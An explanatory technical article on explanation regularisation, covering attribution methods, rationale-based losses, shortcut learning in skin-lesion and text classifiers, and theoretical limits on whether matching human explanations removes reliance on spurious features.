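# Matching human explanations without removing reliance on spurious features

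## Shortcuts, attributions and the explanation loss

Explanation regularisation trains a machine-learning model on reasons as well as answers. During training, a program estimates which parts of each input contributed to the model's output, compares them with the parts a person marked as the reason for the label, and adds a penalty for the difference. Researchers developed the method mainly for image and text classifiers. A related idea appears in reward models, which score chatbots' answers. Some developers train these models on written human critiques. The usual aim is to stop a model from using a shortcut, or spurious feature. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data without the reasoning the task calls for, so it fails when the data change.

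One much-studied shortcut is the coloured patch that appears in some images of skin lesions. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin lesion images from many independent groups. One group, which was studying moles in children, put large coloured patches on the skin beside healthy lesions (*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, 2025). Nauta, Walsh and colleagues retrieved 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign images from the archive (*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, 2021). Patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. In these images, a patch therefore perfectly predicts that a lesion is benign, although it has no medical connection with cancer.

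Nauta and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified 90.2% of the malignant lesions and 75.0% of the benign ones. These two figures don't show any reliance on patches, but the classifier was correct on 99.9% of the benign images with a patch and only 53.7% of those without one. When they pasted patches beside malignant lesions, the share it classified as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

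The shortcut doesn't explain all of that fall. A second classifier was trained on images with skin digitally painted over every patch, and its detection rate also fell, from 83.9% to 51.2%, when patches appeared beside malignant lesions. Its training images showed no patches, so the most likely reason is that a strange bright object disrupts a classifier somewhat, whatever it has learned. The first classifier's detection rate still fell about twice as far.

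Higher accuracy on the same data can't expose the problem because the test images come from the same archive, where a patch marks a benign lesion as reliably as it does in training. A model that relies on patches gets those images right, and accuracy doesn't measure how it did so. On the full test set, the two classifiers performed similarly: the one trained without patches correctly identified 86.8% of malignant lesions and 77.5% of benign ones. Accuracy can even be higher for the model that relies on patches. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), an uncorrected model was more accurate than a corrected one on data that included the patches, but less accurate once they were gone. The archive is still used as a test case, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that an uncorrected model was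 87.5% accurate on images with patches and 61.5% accurate on clean ones.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) attributes shortcuts to labels that under-specify the task. The label "benign" is consistent with a rule about lesions, but for nearly half of the benign images it is equally consistent with a rule about patches. A person who marks the patch as irrelevant supplies information that the label lacks. Using that information in training requires a measure of how much the model depends on the patch.

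### Attribution methods

An attribution gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word) a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. There are many ways to compute attributions, and several of them give different results on a small example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The model in the example has a single input x. Its output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x. The input to explain is x = 2.

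The *input gradient* is the slope of the output with respect to each part of the input, meaning how fast the output changes as that part changes. At x = 2 the output is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

*Gradient times input* multiplies that slope by the value of the input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order (straight-line) estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Here it is 2 × 0 = 0, so it also misses the contribution.

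*Integrated gradients*, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs a baseline, such as an all-black image. It averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. From a baseline of 0 to the input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

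*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces *SHAP*, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, when no feature of the input is known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order, so a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the average output and the model's output for that input.

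Attribution methods can divide the credit differently even when their attributions add up to the same correct total. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Another method changes the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, and averages each number's effect over both possible orders. It gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this example, concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

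*Attention weights* exist only in networks that use attention, chiefly Transformers, the design behind modern language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer mixes information from all the tokens into each token's vector, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix, which sum to one. A common attribution uses the top layer's weights at the position used for classification. This takes almost no computation, but by the top layer each vector already blends information from many words, so a large weight at the position of "wonderful" need not mean that the word itself mattered.

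*Attention rollout* tries to trace attention weights back to the original words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) average the parallel sets of weights within each layer into one table, mix that table half and half with the identity matrix (since each layer also passes its own input straight through), and multiply the tables of all the layers together. On a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, they compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each word in turn. At the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Another limitation is that rollout's scores do not depend on which class the model favours (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing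 for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). Rollout also summarises only attention, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) distinguishes it from the exact evolution of the network's internal vectors.

The literature uses "local" for two different limitations. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) calls a method local if it looks at one layer and global if it takes in all or most of the network. Heo and colleagues call a method local if it describes the model at one input rather than over all inputs. A method that is global in the first sense can therefore be local in the second.

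| Method | Layers covered | Where it examines the model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | all | at the input |
| Gradient times input | all | at the input |
| Integrated gradients | all | along a line from baseline to input |
| SHAP | all | at the input with some features unknown |
| Attention weights | one | at the input |
| Attention rollout | all, through attention only | at the input |

Even the methods that examine more than one point explain one prediction at a time, which matters for training. Heo and colleagues fitted a small network to points on a plane and penalised its gradient along an irrelevant direction. The gradient in that direction was close to zero at every training point, but the decision boundary still varied with the irrelevant feature between those points.

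No method on the list can be singled out as the correct one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that each method defines importance through its own assumptions, such as the choice of baseline. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

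### The joint loss

A human rationale is the set of parts of an input that a person marks as the reason for its label. Explanation regularisation brings it into training through a joint loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = L_task + λ L_expl

L_task is the task loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. L_expl is the explanation loss, the average distance between the model's attributions and the human rationales over the training examples. The weight λ (lambda), which is zero or greater, sets how much the explanation loss counts. At λ = 0, the model trains on the task loss alone. The rationales are needed only during training, and afterwards the model receives inputs without them.

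The guided attribution is the attribution method used to compute L_expl. It has to be differentiable, so that training can reduce the loss by gradient descent, and fast, because training computes it repeatedly. These requirements favour attention weights and simple gradients. Integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations per input, according to its inventors, and computing exact SHAP values quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A non-guided attribution is any other method that a researcher applies after training to check the model.

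The explanation loss comes in two forms. The first penalises attribution on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applied this penalty to input gradients. It penalised gradients on irrelevant parts rather than setting targets for relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant part should be. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used the same form of loss on the skin images. Software located the patches by their colour, and the loss pushed the importance of each patch toward zero. This form is limited because somebody has to know about a shortcut before they can mark it.

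The other form, common for text, pulls attributions toward the parts marked as relevant. It is stricter because it sets a target for every word. When the guided attribution is attention, Ferreira and colleagues divide a total of one equally among the marked words and give every other word zero. They then take the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between score and target.

Suppose a classifier has to judge whether the five-word review "A dull and lifeless film" is positive or negative. In the training data, unhappy reviewers happened to write "film" and happy ones "movie", so "film" is a shortcut. The annotator marks "dull" and "lifeless".

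| | A | dull | and | lifeless | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target from the human rationale | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attention before guidance | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Attention after guidance | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

Before guidance, the gaps are 0.10, 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. Their sum is 1.20, and dividing by the five words gives an explanation loss of 0.24. After guidance, the gaps add up to 0.16 and the loss is 0.032. If the annotator had instead marked "film" as irrelevant, and the penalty were the square of its attribution, the loss would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.0016.

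Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 both before and after. Its task loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, both times. With λ = 1, the value Ferreira and colleagues settled on for attention, the joint loss falls from 0.345 to 0.137. The whole improvement comes from the change in attention weights.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two properties of an explanation are easy to run together here. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people would give as the reason. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what actually produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate the two separately, since an explanation can have either one without the other. The skin images supply all four combinations:

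| | Attribution highlights the lesion | Attribution highlights the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the lesion | plausible and faithful | neither |
| Model uses the patch | plausible, not faithful | faithful, not plausible |

The bottom right cell looks bad but is useful, because a doctor who sees the patch highlighted knows not to trust the model. The bottom left cell is dangerous, and may be the worst case of all, because the explanation is convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

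Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers often score plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those marked by people, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, and the explanation loss is one such score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring words to see whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. The patches are an unusually easy case, since Nauta and colleagues could add or remove the suspected shortcut and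 observe the output without using attribution.

A classifier fresh from ordinary training on the skin images may well sit in the bottom right cell, where it relies on the patch and its attributions show this. The explanation loss pushes attribution off the patch. It falls if the model moves to the top left cell and starts to use the lesion, but it falls just as far if the model moves to the bottom left cell, where only the attribution has changed. Rieger and colleagues expect the model to start using the lesion, on the explicit condition that the explanation method is truthful. What a low L_expl can reveal about the features the model uses depends on whether the method stays truthful while the model is being trained to change its scores, which is an empirical question.

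## The case that human explanations change what a model uses

The people who developed explanation regularisation expected it to change a model's rule as well as its attributions. Their argument starts from the premise that labels leave out information. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, illustrates this with a story about a father teaching his young son what a sports car is. They stand on a motorway bridge, and the father calls out whenever a sports car passes underneath. After ten minutes the boy is sure he understands, and he points to an old red VW Beetle, explaining that all sports cars are red.

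The boy's rule and his father's both fit every example the boy saw. The skin images had the same ambiguity between lesions and patches, and Ross and colleagues consider such ambiguity common in data with many features. Tao and Shokri (2025) still start from this problem in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, noting that repeated runs of the same training algorithm on the same dataset can produce models that have similar accuracy but often disagree about individual cases.

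More data sometimes helps, since a boy who had seen every car in the world would know that some sports cars are blue. It doesn't help if the new data contain the same pattern. Ross also describes a pneumonia dataset, reported on by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, in which patients with asthma died less often than other patients because they usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked. A model that learned this pattern would rate people with asthma as low-risk, though their risk is much higher without that care. More records from the same hospitals would show the same pattern, but a doctor can explain in one sentence why the model shouldn't rely on it.

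A human rationale is a way to put that sentence into training. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then using a penalty to make them fit what experts know should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. Tao and Shokri think that removing a known shortcut is simpler and works better than adding a penalty. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because people's marks can be imprecise, and because a feature may be irrelevant in some examples and important in others.

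### The gradient penalty

The penalty that Ross and colleagues added to the task loss in 2017 is:

λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ )²

Here x_nd is feature d of training example n, and pₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k for that example. A_nd is 1 if a person marked the feature as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features add nothing to the penalty. Each marked feature adds the squared slope of the summed log probabilities with respect to that feature.

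The logarithm matters when the model is confident. Suppose a two-class model converts a score z into a probability p for the first class. The slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of z, while the slope of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the slope of z. At p = 0.99, these multipliers are about 0.01 and −0.98. A penalty on plain probabilities would therefore be very small when the model is confident, even if it relied on a marked feature, and a good shortcut tends to make a model confident. The log version has the opposite weakness, because its multiplier is zero at p = 0.5. Ross and colleagues found that the log version worked best in practice.

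Choosing λ is difficult because accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide when those data also contain the shortcut. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ until the two losses are of similar size, and they used 1,000 in most of their experiments. If λ is far too high, the task loss has little effect and the model does no better than guessing.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with planted shortcuts, or decoys. *Decoy MNIST* adds a small grey square to a random corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), it is 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the shade is random. Without the squares, a small network reached 96% accuracy on test images. With them, it got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Penalising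 gradients on the squares returned test accuracy to the level reached without squares.

Each example in the *Iris-Cancer* dataset combines 30 measurements of a tumour with four measurements of a flower whose species always matches the diagnosis. A network averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. When the network was trained with a penalty for using those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

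A third dataset can be classified by either of two rules. Its images are five by five pixels. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Networks trained on labels alone consistently used the corners. Penalising their use of the corners made them switch to the top row, and intermediate penalties led them to use a mixture of the two. The switch required annotations on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images.

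This last result is weaker evidence than the result on digits. Both rules also hold in the test images, so accuracy doesn't show which one the network used. Ross and colleagues inferred the rule from the network's input gradients, which the penalty acts on directly. In a related experiment on the same images, the penalty did affect accuracy. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, a network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without annotations.

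All of this requires somebody who knows which features are irrelevant. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed a variant called *find-another-explanation*:

1. Train a model on the labels alone.
2. For each training example, mark the features with the largest input gradients (at least 67% as large as the largest one, in many of their experiments).
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked features.
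4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

The procedure produces a series of classifiers that fit the training data for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. On the five-by-five images, the first two models used the two rules, and the third had noisy explanations and low accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy without anyone marking the squares, though by the last repetition some models had started to use the squares again. The procedure can also fail on very simple data. In Ross's example, the data are points on a plane, with one class at the upper right and the other at the lower left. Either coordinate is enough to separate the classes, but the first model uses both, so the procedure marks both and leaves the next model no unpenalised feature to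 use.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes a method in which a person reviews a model's prediction together with its explanation. The person corrects the label if the prediction is wrong, and corrects the explanation if the prediction is right for the wrong reason. The model can then be trained on those corrections using a modified version of the 2017 penalty.

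### Penalising contributions

Some shortcuts can't be marked as a separate region. If every 3 in the training data is red, the colour and the digit are in the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues dealt with such cases by penalising contributions instead of gradients. Their attribution method, *contextual decomposition*, splits the model's score into β, the contribution of a chosen group of features, and γ, the remainder. The method carries the two parts separately through the network, layer by layer, and the penalty applies only to β.

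The group can be a single pixel or many. For coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues pushed the contributions of single pixels toward zero, because one pixel can show a colour but not a shape. The method also uses less memory than a gradient penalty, which requires the gradient of a gradient.

They planted shortcuts in digits and in film reviews, then tested on data where the shortcut was absent or misleading:

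| Planted shortcut | Test accuracy without penalty | With penalty on contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Grey squares (Decoy MNIST) | 60.1% | 97.2% |
| Colour of the digit | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| "text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative ones | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| One article ("the" or "a") for each class | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| One pronoun ("he" or "she") for each class | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The coloured digits were the hardest task. The test images had inverted colours, so a network trained without the penalty was almost always wrong. The penalty raised accuracy to only 31%, which is well above the 10% from guessing but suggests that the network still relied heavily on colour. The 2017 gradient penalty did not help on this task, and Tao and Shokri later found that it rarely beat ordinary training on their own data.

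On the skin images, Rieger and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cancers and false alarms. On test images without patches, an ordinary network scored 0.56, a network trained only on images without patches scored 0.59, and a penalised network scored 0.61. The penalised network's higher score partly answers the suggestion that people should just delete the images containing the shortcut, since this network could also learn from the thousands of benign lesions that had a patch beside them. The differences are small, though, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

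### Rationales for text

Real text seldom contains one shortcut that a researcher can mark and then randomise. Language researchers have often instead trained models so that their attributions shift toward relevant words, and tested them on text from other sources. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared many versions of this approach on two tasks. The first was sentiment classification, with short film reviews as training data. The second was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open.

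They used three kinds of out-of-domain test:

- Unseen datasets pose the same task with text from another source. For sentiment, these were Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. For inference, it was a second collection of sentence pairs called MNLI.
- Contrast sets contain real examples that people have edited slightly to change the correct answer, for instance by replacing "great" with "awful". A model that relies on some other part of the text will miss the change.
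- Functional tests are artificial sentences written from templates to check a single ability, such as coping with negation, typos or a different name.

Joshi and colleagues tried three guided attributions: gradient times input, the attention weights of the last layer, and UNIREX, a method that trains a model to produce the attributions. They combined each with six losses. Five of these, including the mean absolute error, compare every word's score with a target. The sixth, order loss, only requires each marked word to score higher than all the unmarked ones.

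The table gives results with the mean absolute error. The MNLI figures are F1 scores averaged over the three possible answers, and the others are accuracies.

| Training | Short film reviews (same source) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Rationales, gradient times input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Rationales, attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |

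Guidance made no significant difference on text from the same source as the training data, but it helped on every unseen dataset here. The largest gains were on long film reviews, where guidance may have helped partly by preventing the occasional bad run. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 6.8 points with labels alone and 1.3 with gradient times input.

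The choice of method mattered a lot. With gradient times input, order loss gave the best result on MNLI (55.3) but reduced accuracy on long film reviews to 84.5%, lower than with training on labels alone. UNIREX was often no better than training on labels alone, and with one loss its accuracy on long film reviews was 74.7%. A developer couldn't have predicted these differences from the same-source test, where every version scored about 94% on sentiment.

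On contrast sets for film reviews, the share of cases in which a model got the original and all its edited versions right rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with gradient times input and the mean absolute error. For inference, the share rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%. On functional tests, models guided with gradient times input generally failed less often than models trained on labels alone, except when the test involved changing names.

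Rationales for every training example are expensive, so Joshi and colleagues also tried cheaper substitutes. In one experiment they marked every word that appeared in two published lists of emotional words. With gradient times input, the word lists did about as well on unseen datasets as rationales written for each review, perhaps because words such as "awful" keep their meaning in restaurant reviews. The lists did worse on functional tests. On contrast sets, the longer version of the paper reports that they often did better than individual rationales, but the published version reports that they did worse.

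In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues used rationales for only the 5% of reviews in which an ordinary model's top attributions were lowest, meaning that no word stood out much. Accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5%, slightly higher than with all the rationales. But more rationales did not reliably help. With rationales for a random 5% of reviews, accuracy was 92.4%, and with a random half it was 89.8%, the same as with none. It's hard to see why ten times as many rationales should help less, and they don't explain it. On functional tests, only the full set of rationales beat training on labels alone.

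They also compared the time people spend on rationales and on labels. Online workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a review and 110 seconds to mark the rationale for a review whose label they already knew. With 1,000 labelled reviews to start from, adding half an hour of rationale marking (enough for about 16 reviews) gave roughly the same accuracy on unseen datasets as adding 24 hours of labelling (about 615 new reviews).

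That ratio probably overstates the benefit of rationales, because small batches of new labels tended to lower accuracy at first. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the new workers labelled somewhat differently from the original ones. The advantage of rationales also disappeared with larger budgets. On the film-review contrast sets, models got 71.8% of cases fully right at the start, 73.4% after 48 hours of rationales, and 77.1% after 48 hours of labels. Spending the 48 hours on new reviews with both a label and a rationale gave 78.7%.

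*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) trained BERT, a 2018 Transformer, to attend to words marked from human explanations. The training data was SNLI, a popular collection of sentence pairs. It has a known shortcut, since a model can often find the right answer from the hypothesis without using the premise. People had written an explanation for each of the 550,152 training pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a dog swimming towards a camera and the hypothesis says a dog is sleeping in his bed. The explanation is that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. Stacey and colleagues marked "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" and trained the last layer's attention weights toward them. That layer has 12 parallel sets of attention weights, and guiding three of them worked better than guiding all 12.

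| Test data | Labels only | With guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| SNLI pairs that a model using only the hypothesis gets wrong | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MNLI, matched | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| HANS (pairs on which simple rules about syntax fail) | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| ANLI (deliberately difficult pairs) | 31.8% | 31.4% |

These gains are much smaller than those in *ER-TEST*, but they are averages over 25 runs, and every change except the small drop on ANLI was statistically significant. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets among the words, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training.

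Stacey and colleagues also measured how much attention went to the premise. With all 12 sets guided, its share in the last layer rose from 23% to 51%, which is unsurprising because the explanation loss rewards it. The share in the layer below, which they did not guide, also rose, from 31% to 54%. This suggests that the training did more than adjust the weights that the loss measured. They think the greater attention to the premise may explain why the gain was larger on pairs that can't be solved from the hypothesis alone.

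### From better scores to different reasons

These results date from 2017 to 2022 and come from small networks or early Transformers. More recent tests have been less encouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that penalties on attributions raised agreement with human marks by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when a shortcut stopped working.

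The earlier studies all take higher accuracy on changed or unfamiliar data as a sign that the model uses different features. Ross concludes from the decoy experiments that "gradient regularization actually changes why our model makes predictions". Rieger and colleagues find that accuracy on the coloured digits rises as they strengthen the penalty, and infer that the penalty reduces the network's bias towards colour. Joshi and colleagues suggest that lower failure rates on functional tests mean fewer shortcuts, and Stacey and colleagues conclude that their models learned from features that generalise better.

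This inference is sound for Decoy MNIST. The test images change only the shade of the squares, and a random shade carries no information about the digit. A network that gets 96% of those images right must be using the digit itself.

The case is much weaker for the sentiment models. Restaurant reviews differ from film reviews in topic, vocabulary and length, so a model could do better on them without relying more on the words that people marked. The extra loss term might instead have made training more stable, which would also fit the smaller spread between runs. Accuracy on a new dataset doesn't show how much the models rely on the marked words, so researchers would have to measure that directly.

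## The case that a model can match the explanation and keep the shortcut

The explanation loss depends only on the scores that one attribution method gives at the training examples, and many different functions produce the same scores. Some use the features that people marked, and others use the shortcut. The task loss doesn't rule out the functions that use the shortcut, since the shortcut predicts the training labels. If anything, it favours them, because a model that doesn't use the easy feature has to fit the labels with a harder one.

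Attributions can change without any change in predictions partly because of softmax, the function that most classifiers use to turn a score for each class into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same function of the input to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this addition can still give any single score an arbitrary gradient. The 2017 gradient penalty avoids this problem because it uses log probabilities, but it has a different weakness, which a model with two inputs is enough to demonstrate.

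### A shortcut with almost no gradient

Suppose x₁ is a relevant feature and x₂ is a shortcut that is always either +1 or −1. A classifier computes the following logit (the score that it converts into a probability):

0.5 x₁ + 3 tanh(20 x₂)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and the factor of 20 squeezes nearly all of that rise between x₂ = −0.1 and x₂ = 0.1. The second term therefore works like a switch, adding 3 to the logit when x₂ is +1 and subtracting 3 when x₂ is −1.

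At both of those values the switch is almost perfectly flat, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is about 10⁻¹⁵, so a gradient penalty on x₂ is practically zero even with λ = 1,000. But if x₁ = 1, flipping x₂ from +1 to −1 moves the logit from 3.5 to −2.5 and the probability from 0.97 to 0.08.

A classifier whose logit is 0.5 x₁ + 3 x₂ gives the same output as the previous one for every input that can occur in the data, but its gradient with respect to x₂ is 3 everywhere. With λ = 1,000, the 2017 penalty at x₁ = x₂ = 1 would be about 8,000. The two classifiers therefore get very different penalties even though they rely equally on the shortcut.

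A second attribution method, integrated gradients, can reveal the switch. The line it follows from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) crosses part of the steep region, so x₂ gets a score of 3 and x₁ gets 0.5.

The result of this check depends on where the logit changes steeply with x₂. Suppose the logit is 0.5 x₁ + 3 tanh(20(x₂ + 0.5)), which moves the steep region to around x₂ = −0.5. The outputs on the data are practically unchanged, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is still below a millionth. But the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) no longer crosses the steep region, so integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of about 0 for the input (1, 1). It gives x₂ a score of −6 when x₂ is −1, so a researcher who looked at both kinds of example would still find the shortcut.

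*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any attribution score and any way the output could vary with a feature in a region around an example, some model has both. The result covers methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline and which treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. The proof requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside that region and the class of models to include simple piecewise-linear functions, as neural networks do.

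A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature. In the worst case, using the score to infer how the model behaves is no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Input gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary.

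This shows that such functions exist, but not that training finds them. The tanh classifier is steep where there are no training examples. If some examples had x₂ close to 0, where the gradient is 60, the penalty on them would be very large. Decoy MNIST has similar gaps, since each digit's square has one fixed shade in the training images. A network could in principle be flat at each of those shades and steep between them. But the penalty restored accuracy when Ross and colleagues tried it, so their networks did not learn such a function.

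### A shortcut inside a marked word

Attention weights allow a similar mismatch. Take the review from earlier, "A dull and lifeless film", in which "film" is the shortcut and the annotator marked "dull" and "lifeless". Suppose a Transformer with two layers works like this:

1. In the lower layer, the positions of "dull" and "lifeless" put all their attention on "film". Their vectors now carry information about "film" as well as about their own words, which the layer passes straight through.
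2. In the top layer, the position used for classification puts half its attention on "dull" and half on "lifeless".
3. The classifier uses only the information that came from "film". It predicts a negative review for "film" and a positive one for "movie".

The top layer's attention matches the human rationale exactly, so the explanation loss is zero. Replacing "film" with "movie" still reverses the prediction.

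Attention rollout would help detect the shortcut here because it includes the lower layer. If the classification position attends only to itself in the lower layer, rollout gives "film" a score of 0.25 and the two marked words 0.125 each. Deleting or replacing "film" would be a more direct test.

Attention layers already mix information between positions, but it is less clear whether guidance encourages this particular pattern. When Stacey and colleagues guided the last layer's attention, attention in the layer below also shifted toward the premise, the opposite of what this example suggests. Tests on other trained text classifiers are needed to show how common the problem is.

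### Why a local penalty needs a smooth model

Heo and colleagues give the most developed argument that gradient penalties can fail in training. They say a penalty at the training points controls the model elsewhere only if the model is very smooth, meaning its output changes slowly as the input changes. But smoothness also limits how strongly the output can respond to relevant features.

Their two theorems concern a regression problem with a relevant feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂. To make the problem tractable, they replace the neural network with a *Gaussian process*, which starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it using the training data. The distribution has a mean of zero, and the following formula (the squared exponential kernel) gives the relation between the function's values at two inputs x and x′:

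k(x, x′) = exp( −½ [ (x₁ − x₁′)²/θ₁² + (x₂ − x₂′)²/θ₂² ] )

The length scales θ₁ and θ₂ determine how far one has to move along each feature before the function's values become nearly unrelated. Large length scales give smooth functions. Heo and colleagues assume that 1/θ₁² and 1/θ₂² each follow a gamma distribution with mean α/β, so a small α/β means a smooth function in both directions. Smoothing only along x₂ would avoid the drawback, but they argue that deep networks have no separate smoothness setting for each feature.

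The first theorem covers the gradient penalty in an ideal form. It assumes that the slope along x₂ is exactly zero at every training point. If the shortcut then changes by δ, the output changes as follows:

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

Here Θ means "of the order of". The bound grows with the size of the change in the shortcut and with α/β. Heo and colleagues conclude that α/β must be very small for the function to be robust, even though the penalty has had its full effect at the training points.

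This is better read as a scaling argument than as a guaranteed minimum change, because the Θ omits factors that depend on the training data and can be negative. The derivation also assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance along x₂ to any training point.

The second theorem covers *robust training*, which trains the model to give the right answer even when the shortcut changes:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C (α/β) δ_max f_max

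In this bound, f_max is the largest output, and δ_max is the greatest distance along x₂ from any possible input to its nearest training point. C measures the gaps left by robust training. It is the greatest distance along x₂ from any possible input to the nearest input on which the model's loss is below a small threshold. If the loss is low everywhere, C is zero and changing the shortcut has no effect.

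The advantage over the gradient penalty is that a developer can reduce C without reducing α/β. But C describes how well robust training has worked, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular training method will make C small.

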